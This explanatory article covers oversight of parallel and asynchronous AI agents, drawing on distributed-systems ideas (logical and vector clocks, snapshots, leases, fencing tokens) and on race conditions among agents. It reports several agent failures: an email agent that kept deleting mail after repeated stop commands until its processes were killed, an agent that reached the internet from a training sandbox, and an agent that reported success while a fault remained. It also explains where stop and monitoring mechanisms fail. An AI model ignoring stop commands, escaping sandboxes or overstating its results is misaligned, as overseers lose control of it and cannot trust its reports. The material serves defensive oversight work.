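# Overseeing AI agents that act concurrently and asynchronously

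## How agents run in parallel and how they are overseen

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Oversight is what people and other programs do to keep those actions within bounds, from approving particular actions to stopping the agent and repairing the damage. In the simplest case, one person watches one agent work one step at a time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, reports that many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 still worked in a single conversational thread, but that by February 2026 systems of several agents were running for hours on their own. When such agents work on the same files and servers, an overseer can check every step and still miss their combined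 effect.

### Agents, tool calls, reads and writes

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent, as Anthropic acknowledges. A workable definition is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with or without a person watching. A tool is any operation the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as opening a file or searching the web. A tool call is one request by the agent to read or change something outside itself, and most oversight consists of inspecting these calls.

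The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, carries out the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore treat a working agent as the combination of the model, the harness, the environment the agent acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Approval prompts, permission rules and monitoring sit in the harness, so supervision of the same model can range from tight to almost none, depending on the product.

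Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, describes a short session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, the code and its tests, then edits the code and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then writes a message with no tool calls, which ends the loop. The job takes five tool calls in three rounds, and the results of each round go back to the model before it chooses the next step.

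Reading those two files left them unchanged, while editing one changed it. This difference between reads and writes determines what can safely happen at the same time. Any number of reads can run at once, in any order, as long as nothing is written in the meantime. Anthropic's software follows this rule when the model requests several calls at once. Read-only tools can run together, while tools that change things run one after another "to avoid conflicts". The software treats the shell, the program that executes typed commands, as a tool that changes things, which makes sense because one command may list files and the next may delete them.

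When outsiders supply a tool, the harness has to rely on someone else's description of it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker declare whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The standard treats a tool without labels as the worst case on all four. But the labels are only hints, and a tool marked read-only can still delete files. A harness that relies on the label would run such a tool without a confirmation prompt and alongside other calls.

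### From one request to many agents

The session above had a single agent, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use many agents for one request. It does this through subagents, which are workers that another agent starts for a side task and that report back only a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent launched from the main conversation starts in the background by default, and the main agent gets the result as a notification in a later turn. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once, and they can start subagents of their own, up to three layers down.

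For larger jobs, the model writes a script that launches dozens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the default limits as 16 agents at a time and 1,000 per run. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also describes agent teams, in which a lead agent assigns work to several full sessions that message each other directly. Agents from different companies can also work together. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, documents a setup in which a coordinating agent assigns an application's user interface to Claude Code and its server code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then waits for both to finish.

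Agents can run alongside background jobs, which are commands that continue after the agent has moved on, such as a long test suite. A Claude Code subagent can leave a background job running even after its own turn ends.

All these workers share state, meaning anything that more than one agent can read or change: a code repository, a database, a cluster of servers, even a to-do list. The rule that writes go one after another covers only the calls that one agent makes in one turn, so two agents can each obey it and still edit the same file at the same moment. Anthropic advises giving each session its own working copy of the repository. Agent teams get no separate copies, so for them it advises assigning each teammate different files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose early versions gave subagents the same tools as the main agent. Its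 designers later removed the subagents' to-do list tools to prevent race conditions, which are faults in which the result depends on accidental timing.

### Parallel, long-running and asynchronous

"Parallel", "long-running" and "asynchronous" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Work is parallel when many tasks happen at once, and long-running when a single task takes hours or days. It is asynchronous when whoever requests it carries on without waiting for an answer.

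An agent's work can be parallel, asynchronous or long-running without being the other two. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which independent tool calls from one step may run in parallel. This loop is not asynchronous, because the model gets all the outputs back before it reasons again. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), a single agent works asynchronously, continuing while its calls are still running. A task manager tracks the unfinished calls, and the system holds back sensitive ones until it has confirmation. An agent that spends all night converting a database alone, checking each result before the next step, is long-running but neither parallel nor asynchronous.

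Parallel work can shorten a run. Anthropic lists subagents among the reasons that stretches of unattended work might get shorter, although the longest stretches in Claude Code nearly doubled over three months, to more than 45 minutes. The length of a run also doesn't show how much authority the agent has, so Zhu and Cai separate persistence over time from delegated authority. An agent may run for a week with read-only access, or for ten seconds with the password to a live database.

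"Concurrent", in its loose sense, describes any tasks whose running times overlap.

### When an overseer can step in

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its causal role. A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, which Baum and Laux call a gate. A person is "on the loop" when the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result, which they call a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A command that runs only if the overseer clicks yes is behind a gate, so it waits while the overseer is away. A command that runs in ten seconds unless the overseer clicks no is behind a switch, so it runs even if nobody is watching.

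People can oversee a system before, during or after its actions. In synchronous oversight, a person watches as things happen and can step in before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux also call oversight synchronous, "with latency", when a reviewer looks at a day's decisions in one batch and nothing goes out until the reviewer clears the batch, because the reviewer can still stop each decision. In asynchronous oversight, a person goes through logs or audits later and can change only how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits on what the system may do before it acts, then revises them based on how it behaves.

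Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a real case in which people reviewed an AI's conversations after they took place. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, and their feedback was used to update the assistant once in that time. They remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, which is understandable, since the students had already received the answers. Faas and colleagues expect more oversight to take this form as agents spread, because it scales.

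One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can only adjust the braking's trigger settings in advance. Similarly, a Claude Code user answers permission prompts and can interrupt the agent as it works, read the transcript afterwards, and write rules beforehand that allow or forbid particular tools. Programs can also fill these positions. For instance, an automated check can block a tool call before it runs.

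Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, held by someone prepared and able to use it. On their account, a person who must click "approve" every time and does so without judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Product documentation uses the term more loosely. Anthropic describes its permission modes, which determine when the agent must ask, as a control on "how much human oversight you want". The looser usage is too common to avoid, but the strict one carries a sound warning about approving without judgment, which matters even more with parallel agents. When background subagents need permission, their prompts all arrive in the user's main session. If the user answers one of them by granting permission for the rest of the session, Anthropic's software applies the grant to the whole session, including the main conversation, so an approval meant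 for one subagent can loosen the restrictions on all of them.

Setting limits in advance avoids large numbers of prompts, and Baum and Laux suggest that it may remain workable where agents act too fast, too opaquely or at too large a scale for anyone to react. Their argument is structural, and they do not test it. Someone still has to foresee what the limits must cover, and according to Model Context Protocol, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

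### What step-by-step oversight takes for granted

Checking actions one by one works well for a single agent that waits for each check. This approach depends on three assumptions, which concurrency breaks in different ways.

1. Actions come one at a time. With twenty subagents at work the calls interleave, and the effect of one may depend on others that the overseer judged separately or never saw.
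2. The world holds still while the overseer decides. Other agents keep writing while a person reads the request, so the facts that made an action safe may have changed before the click.
3. An action can wait, or someone can take it back. Agents that need the result may stall or go ahead without it while the action waits, and once it has run they may build on it, so that reversing it no longer restores what was there before.

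Irreversible actions look rare when tool calls are counted one at a time. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public developer interface, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer. This figure probably understates how many actions in multi-agent work are irreversible, because Claude classified each call separately and Anthropic could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. For example, a file edit looks reversible on its own but is much less so after three other agents have read the file and acted on it.

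### Transactions and commits

Database engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and two of their terms are useful for agents. A transaction is a group of actions that count as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, money leaves one account and arrives in another, and a system that managed only half of that would be broken. The commit is the moment when a transaction's effects become final and visible to others. Before the commit, the system can throw the work away and nobody will have relied on it. Afterwards, putting things right takes a new action, such as a second transfer in the opposite direction. (Programmers also say "commit" when they save a snapshot in their own copy of a repository. Colleagues cannot see that snapshot until the programmer shares it, so it is not a commit in the database sense.)

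Agents come close to this when each one works in a separate copy of the repository and then proposes its changes for merging. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a command that splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents in this way. Merging then serves as the commit, and a person can inspect the proposed changes first. The separate copy protects only files, though. If an agent sends an email while working, rejecting its changes won't undo that.

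Where agents lack even that protection, a task that fails partway leaves some of its effects in place. In Anthropic's scripted workflows, an agent that stops producing output for too long restarts from the same prompt, up to five times. Any files that the old attempt changed stay changed, but the new attempt does not get the old transcript, so it has no record of who made those changes.

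## The order of events and the delay of a stop command

An overseer who wants to know what a group of agents did usually starts with a log and sorts it by time. This works when one program on one machine writes every entry. Agents on several machines stamp their entries using different clocks, which are not exactly synchronized. Suppose agent A edits a configuration file at 12:00:00.100 by its own clock and messages agent B, which deploys the new version 50 milliseconds later. If B's clock runs 200 milliseconds behind A's, the deployment gets the stamp 11:59:59.950. The sorted log then shows the deployment before the edit, so if the edit led to an outage, anyone looking for the cause would rule it out. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls this reversed order a causal inversion.

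Better clocks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) puts the drift of a typical crystal clock at no more than one part in a million, or about 0.09 seconds a day. Correcting a clock also causes problems, because it can jump forwards or backwards when software resets it. *Logical clocks*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, adds that many events in a busy system may share a timestamp, and that sorting by time of day imposes an order on events that didn't influence each other.

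### Happened-before

Lamport's solution was to define order without any clocks. His system consists of processes that exchange messages, and each process is a sequence of events. For present purposes an agent together with its harness is a process, and its events are the tool calls it makes and the messages it sends and receives. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in these cases only:

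1. Both events belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*: if *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*, then *a* → *b*.

Two events are concurrent, in the strict sense, when neither happened before the other. Lamport writes "*a* happened before *b*" as *a* → *b*, and reads it as meaning that *a* could have affected *b*. *a* may still have had no effect on *b*, since an agent can receive a message and not use it.

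The relation is a partial order, which means that some pairs of events have no order. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother is an ancestor of her grandchild, but neither of two cousins is an ancestor of the other. Concurrent events also can't be sorted into groups that share a moment, because an action by agent C can be concurrent with both A's edit and B's deployment, even though the edit happened before the deployment.

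Lamport then added counters, now known as logical clocks. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If *a* → *b*, then *a* gets the smaller number. With an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, the numbers put all events in a single order, which processes can use to agree on, say, which of them gets a shared resource next. (Databases can go further and choose a serial order in advance.) But many orders fit the same events, so part of the chosen order is arbitrary, and a smaller number doesn't show that one event could have affected another.

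### A worked example with three agents

A vector clock fixes this by having each agent keep a list of counters, one for every agent, instead of a single number. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to every message. When a message arrives, the receiver adds one to its own counter and sets each of the others to the larger of its current value and the value in the message.

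This example adds a third agent, C, to the two from before. C rotates a key, which means it replaces a secret credential with a new one. To keep the numbers small, we count A's edit and message as one event, and B's receipt of the message and its deployment as another.

| Event | Vector clock (A, B, C) | Lamport's single counter |
|---|---|---|
| A edits the configuration and tells B | (1,0,0) | 1 |
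| B deploys it | (1,1,0) | 2 |
| C rotates a key on its own | (0,0,1) | 1 |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its entries is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. The edit at (1,0,0) therefore happened before the deployment at (1,1,0). The key rotation is concurrent with both, because they each have a larger first entry and the rotation has a larger third entry. Lamport's single counter gives the rotation 1 and the deployment 2, which could lead a reader to assume that the rotation happened first.

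If the deployed service now breaks, a monitor can treat A's edit as a possible cause because information could have flowed from the edit to the failure, but this doesn't prove that the edit caused it. The monitor can also rule out C's rotation if the recorded messages are the only way the agents can affect each other, which is often not the case.

### Hidden channels

Suppose the keys are in a shared file. C writes the new key there before the database accepts it, B's deployment reads the file, and the service can't log in. No log records the write or the read, so the file is a hidden channel, meaning a path of influence missing from the record. The vector clocks are the same as before, (0,0,1) for the rotation and (1,1,0) for the deployment, so the monitor clears the action that broke the service.

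In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first because the phone call took place outside it. No method that uses only recorded events can correct this error. Agents can also influence each other through many channels that may go unrecorded, such as shared folders, databases, web pages, and tickets that one agent closes and another happens to read.

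One remedy is for the software that manages the file to store C's vector clock alongside the new key. B then picks up that clock when it reads the file, and the clock on its deployment becomes (1,1,1). The rotation's clock, (0,0,1), is now smaller than the deployment's, so the rotation is again a possible cause. Most of the work is in covering every shared file and database, since missing one can lead an investigator to rule out the agent responsible.

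Lamport's other remedy is to synchronize physical clocks so closely that no influence can outrun their error. Let ε be the largest difference between any two clocks, κ the rate at which a clock can drift, and μ a lower bound on the time influence needs to travel from one process to another. Anomalies are impossible if

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

Because κ is tiny, this means the clocks must agree to within the shortest travel time. Lamport also proved that exchanging messages can keep the difference between clocks below about *d*(2κτ + ξ), where *d* is the largest number of links between any two processes, τ is the time between messages on each link, and ξ is the unpredictable part of the delay. For two machines with a direct link that exchange a message every minute, with 10 milliseconds of unpredictable delay, this gives 0.12 + 10, or about 10.1 milliseconds. That is easily close enough for a phone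 call, but not when one server can read what another wrote a millisecond earlier.

### Causal logs for agents

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies these tools to language-model agents by adding vector clocks to a framework for writing multi-agent workflows. In the main example, one agent tests a code change, another checks its security, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if the latest test result it knows of is a pass, the latest security result it knows of is clear, and both results are for the version up for merging.

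The committer may learn that the tests passed and decide to merge while the report of a later test failure is still in transit. The rule permits this merge. A monitor that sorts the log by sending time would place the failure before the merge, and could easily accuse the committer of ignoring it. With the vector clock, the monitor can tell that the committer could not have known about the failure. This helps when someone is investigating an agent for misconduct, but the committer still merges the faulty code. To prevent that, the committer would have to wait until the test agent confirmed that no checks remained.

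Bollig proves, with the central theorem checked by computer, that each agent's monitor correctly evaluates such rules from the information that has reached it. The overhead is small for a small group. With four participants, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, going from 2 participants to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17.0 kilobytes. Bollig also had a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write such rules from short descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. All six final versions worked. In one run, the agent first checked the wrong participant's history, then found the mistake through its own tests.

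The growth in size matters for large deployments, since a plain vector clock for 16,384 participants, at eight bytes a counter, would add about 131 kilobytes to every message. *Accurate Distributed Tracing* describes a compressed clock that approximates the causal order, with a false-positive rate below one in 10,000 at that size. Version numbers can be enough for agents that share only one file. *Token Coherence* (2026), which studies how agents keep shared documents consistent, numbers the versions of each document as a central authority accepts them, which gives the order of writes to that document. Full vector clocks may become necessary when a change to one document depends on a change to another, as B's deployment did on C's key.

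### Snapshots of a system that keeps moving

Instead of reading a log, an overseer may ask the agents what they are doing now. If the overseer polls them one after another, the combined answers can describe a situation that never existed, because each answer describes a different moment.

If only an agent holding a permit may deploy, a monitor that polls agents one at a time can miscount the permits even when every answer is true at the time the agent gives it. Suppose A has the only permit. The monitor polls A, which reports that it has the permit and then passes it to B. When the monitor polls B, B also reports having it, so the monitor raises an alarm about two permits. Polling in the other order can miss the permit altogether. B reports that it has none, A sends it the permit, and A then reports that it has none either.

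*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) uses nearly the same example, in which two processes pass a token back and forth. A snapshot has to be consistent, which means that if it includes an event, it must also include everything that happened before that event (*Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, CSE 138 notes). The double permit fails this test because the snapshot includes B receiving the permit but not A sending it. The lost permit passes, so a snapshot must also include messages in transit.

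Chandy and Lamport's method needs no common clock and doesn't pause the work. It uses a special message called a marker:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state, then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel the marker came on as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
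3. A process that has already recorded its state keeps a list of what arrives on each other incoming channel until the marker comes through. That list is the channel's recorded content.

The snapshot contains one permit in both of these cases. If A starts the snapshot while it has the permit, it records "permit here", sends the marker, then sends the permit. B gets the marker before the permit and records that it has nothing. If B starts the snapshot, it records that it has nothing and sends a marker to A. If A sends the permit before that marker arrives, A records that it has nothing and B records the permit as in transit.

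The recorded state may still never have existed. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the system could have reached it from the state in which the recording began, and could then have reached the state in which the recording ended. This is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock or the end of all work. A stable property that holds in the snapshot also holds in the system by the time the recording ends. If it doesn't hold in the snapshot, it didn't hold when the recording began, though it may have become true since. The snapshot proves little about temporary conditions, such as two agents having the same file open.

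The method assumes that channels deliver every message in order and that every process takes part. A harness can handle markers without involving the model, but an outside mail server won't take part, so the snapshot omits whatever an agent has asked the server to do.

### A stop command is one more message

After an overseer sends a stop command, a snapshot can confirm that all the agents have stopped. But the command takes time to arrive, and an agent keeps working in the meantime. If the overseer sends the command at noon, the agent deletes a file one second later, and the command arrives one second after that, the deletion and the sending of the command are concurrent. The log lists the deletion after the command, but only actions taken after the agent receives the command count as disobedience.

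"Received" is also ambiguous for language models. The harness may have the message while the model is still working through an earlier step, and the model can't respond to the message until it is in the model's input. A log used to assign blame should record both when the harness received the message and when it entered the model's input.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was unable to stop an AI agent from her phone while it was clearing out her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. Yue had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail,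 so she ran to the computer it was running on. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only once she killed all the processes on that machine.

The extent of the damage is less certain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Both entries rely on Yue's account.

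According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to make room, and her original instruction was lost. This explains why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why three new commands failed to stop it. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished its loop, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with both. The first would be a fault in the harness and the second a fault in the model, so they need different fixes. In either case, the stop commands depended on the agent to stop itself, whereas killing the processes did not.

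When an agent runs for a long time before it stops, the stop command can also have little to do with the delay. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for 2.5 hours. A total like this can include detection lag, the time before anyone notices, which a faster stop command would not shorten.

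### Cancellation and safe points

The gentlest way to stop an agent is to ask it to stop, and most standards for agent tools take this approach. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets an agent's software, the client, tell a tool's server to drop a request. The server should stop, but it may ignore the message if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work. According to the standard, the message may arrive after the work is done.

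It also advises the client to ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. This is sensible for a program that no longer needs the result, but bad for oversight. If an agent requests a refund, a person cancels the request, and the refund goes through anyway, the late response may be the best evidence that the money has gone, so a harness should at least log it. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agent software, makes the outcome easier to see. The receiver sends a response that marks the cancellation if it cancels, and its normal response if it has already finished or doesn't cancel.

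For jobs that take minutes or hours, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* gives the client a reference number it can use to check progress. Cancellation is explicitly cooperative, meaning that the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, and a task can still end as "completed" after the acknowledgement. Cancelling a task in Model Context Protocol (2025) returned its final state, whereas the newer mechanism returns an empty acknowledgement. The client is also allowed to stop tracking the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, but an overseer should keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

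A server or agent that does cooperate will ideally stop at a safe point, where nothing is half done. Suppose an agent is changing a password that must match in three services. It can safely stop before the first change or after the third, but if it stops in between, the services can't connect to each other. Stopping only at safe points guarantees that the work halts in a state somebody planned for. However, it can delay the stop by up to the longest stretch between safe points, and an agent stuck partway through a stretch never reaches the next one.

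A time limit partly deals with stuck work. Model Context Protocol recommends one for every request, with a maximum that applies even if the server keeps reporting progress. But a timeout shows only that no answer came. Lamport pointed out that a failed process can be distinguished from a paused one only by the passage of time. Killing the process avoids the wait and needs no cooperation, but it can interrupt the agent between the first password and the second, and someone then has to repair the half-finished work.

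### Orphaned subagents

An agent that has started subagents or background jobs is harder to stop, because they may keep running after it is killed. Those that do are called orphans. They may still have their permissions, and they no longer have an agent to report to.

Timing makes orphans easy to miss. Suppose a lead agent asks for a new subagent, and the overseer kills the lead before the subagent appears on any list. The overseer then stops everything on the list, but the new subagent starts a moment later. As with the lost permit, the problem is a message in transit, in this case the request to start an agent. A better sequence blocks new starts first, then passes the stop down from parent to child, and only then kills the parents. This takes one message delay per layer and reaches every subagent whose chain of parents is intact. It doesn't reach the children of a parent that has already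 crashed.

Tool calls can become orphans too. According to the *Cancellation* page for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, a cancel message on newer connections can't reach a request that is already running. The program that made the call gets a "cancelled" error, but the server runs the request to completion. Anyone watching the agent's side would believe the work had stopped. Killing every process on a machine, as Yue did, stops all the orphans on that machine but not work already handed to other servers.

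### Leases

All the methods so far require the overseer to reach something. With a lease, the agent instead has to keep getting permission, and it stops when the permission runs out. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They designed it for computers that keep local copies of files. While a computer has a lease on a file, the server blocks any change to the file that the computer hasn't approved. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits for the lease to expire.

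An overseer can use this as a stop by granting each agent a short lease on its tools and renewing it for as long as all is well. To stop an agent, the overseer stops renewing its lease. The agent's authority then ends at a known time, even if the network is down and every message to the agent is lost. Orphans lose their authority too, provided they need leases of their own.

An agent holding a lease has to stop a little early, because the lease takes time to arrive and clocks differ. In Gray and Cheriton's formula, the usable term is the granted term minus the delivery time and an allowance for clock error. With a 10-second lease, 0.1 seconds for delivery and 0.5 seconds for clock error, the agent has 9.4 seconds.

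Shorter leases stop agents sooner but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping files consistent to 10 per cent of its level with no lease, and longer leases reduced it little further. Agents are a different workload, but 100 agents with 10-second leases need only about 10 renewals a second. A network fault that blocks renewals also stops agents that were doing nothing wrong, which is a greater drawback than the extra traffic. A lease can also expire between safe points, so the three passwords may still end up different.

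### Fencing tokens

A lease only works if something checks it, and an agent's own harness is the wrong place for the final check. Kleppmann (2016) describes the problem for locks shared between computers. A program can check that its lease is valid and then freeze before it writes. If the lease expires during the freeze and another program takes over, the first program still carries out its write when it resumes. Moving the check closer to the write doesn't help, because the program can still freeze between the two. Network delays can cause the same fault without any freeze. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held up packets for about 90 seconds, far longer than a 10-second lease.

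The fix is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a client acquires the lease. Every write must include the number. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and freezes until its lease expires. Client 2 gets token 34 and writes to the storage server. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the server rejects it because it has already processed a write with token 34. The check doesn't depend on the time or on whether client 1 is frozen, slow or disobedient. etcd, which many programs use to coordinate, comes with a small demonstration of the fault and the fix.

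Until a request with token 34 reaches the server, the highest number it has processed is still 33, and it will accept a delayed write from client 1. An overseer who wants to shut out an agent therefore has to present a new number to every server the agent can write to, not just issue one. The agent is shut out of each server only once the number arrives there.

From then on the server refuses the old agent's writes, whatever the agent does. Earlier writes remain, so if the agent had already changed one of three passwords, that one stays changed and the agent can't change the other two. The token has no effect on a server that doesn't check it. For an outside email or payment service, the overseer has to withdraw the agent's login, and the agent's last requests may reach the service before that command does.

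## Race conditions and stale views

A fencing token blocks writes from an agent that has lost its right to write, but it doesn't help when two agents both have that right and spoil each other's work. This is a race condition, in which whether the same actions from the same starting point produce the right result depends on accidental timing. It can happen without any program crashing or any agent making a mistake. Agents run into three main forms: the lost update, the check-to-use gap and write skew.

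### Lost updates

Suppose a shared file records that 10 servers are in use. Agent A adds 5 and agent B adds 3, so the file should end at 18.

1. A reads 10.
2. B reads 10.
3. A writes 15.
4. B writes 13.

The file ends at 13, which leaves out A's five servers. This is a lost update, in which both agents read the same version and the later write overwrites the earlier one. If B had read the file after A's write, the total would have been right. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents that share text, uses nearly the same definition: two agents read one version, each prepares a change, and both commit against that version without reading again after the first commit.

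Coding agents can erase each other's changes when they write whole files. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that multi-agent systems need better control of concurrent access, describes one agent speeding up a function while another fixes a bug elsewhere in the same file. Each agent writes back its own copy of the file, so the later write erases the other agent's change, and neither agent gets an error. Git would combine the two edits or flag a conflict at a merge, but not if both agents write to the same working copy. The fault also occurs in released software. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, by running the project's own regression test.

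### Check-to-use gaps

A check-to-use gap is the time between checking a condition and acting on it. Security engineers call the resulting fault TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a web browser agent has to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, the agent decides to buy, and the price changes to $700 before the click. The button is still in the same place, so the click works and the agent overpays.

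Jiang and colleagues define the fault in terms of what an action refers to. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page at the check and *s*₂ its state at the use. An action *a* is vulnerable when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂),

where Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. The second condition is there because most changes do no harm. If an advert reloads at the bottom of the page, the state is different but the click still buys the same ticket at the same price.

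Ordinary software has the same problem. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes two copies of a program that kept the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, up to date. One copy ran slowly, and its earlier check was stale by the time it applied its plan. The other copy found an outdated plan in use and deleted it during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database in that region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the event began late on October 19, 2025 and lasted until the following afternoon.

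### Write skew

In write skew, two actions change different things, and each is acceptable given what the agent taking it read, but together they break a rule. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. One agent tries to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another tries to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. Each checks the total and finds that its transfer would bring it to 10, which is within the limit. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11.

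The transfers came from different accounts, so none overwrote another. A safeguard that looks only for two agents changing the same record would therefore miss the problem. Peng also ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. Systems that checked the rule and then made the transfer let through about 80.

### Why agents are more exposed than ordinary programs

A program that reads a number, adds 5 and writes the result usually finishes within milliseconds. An agent's tools are just as fast, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the model reasons for seconds or minutes between reading and writing. The slides for *Position* call this the conflict window. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one lands in a window of *w* seconds is

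1 − e^(−λ*w*).

If changes arrive at random, averaging one a minute, the chance of at least one change during a 10-millisecond window is about 0.02 per cent. For a 30-second window, the chance is 39 per cent.

Agents also read much more than they need. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that search entire repositories and list every object in a cluster before doing anything. This raises λ, because more of the changes that other agents make affect something the agent has read. If an agent reads 20 files that each change once an hour on average, and then works for three minutes, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them has changed by the time it finishes. Most such changes won't matter to the task, but it is difficult to tell which ones do.

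Finally, an agent may act on a value that has since changed. Lyu and colleagues explain that a model's context, the text it works from, only grows, so a value returned by a tool stays there as a fixed premise until the agent reads it again or receives a message about the change. In Khan's hypothetical example, an agent booking a flight reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent books the flight for the 14th, and no part of the system reports an error.

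How often this happens in practice is unclear. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found agents writing from stale values in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the lowest and highest workloads to produce extreme results, so the main finding is that the rate depends on the task. Surveys of failures don't give a clear rate either. Yang and colleagues attribute the 36.9 per cent of failures that one taxonomy calls "inter-agent misalignment" to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan reads that taxonomy as a list of reasoning and coordination mistakes, and argues that it largely lacks concurrency faults because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. Khan's reading seems safer, since agents can misunderstand each other even when everything they have read is current.

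### The canary case

Lyu and colleagues recorded a complete race on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of servers. A deployment specifies which packaged copy of a program, or image, a service should run. A faulty update had put three services (geo, profile and reservation) on the wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment.

Agent B's unrelated job was to prepare a canary release for geo. A canary is a second deployment that takes a small share of live traffic, so that problems show up before they affect everyone. B had to read which image geo was using and create a canary with the same image. The canary would run no copies of the program until the next release window.

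| Time | Event | Effect on what the agents believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update has put geo and two other services on a bad image | |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A believes that three need repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B believes that this is the image to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the bad image | A's list is now out of date |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | B's value for geo is now out of date |

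A then ran a closing check that showed the canary, but judged that the canary was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. Both agents reported success, although the cluster still had a canary on the bad image. The canary would raise no alarm until it received live traffic in the release window.

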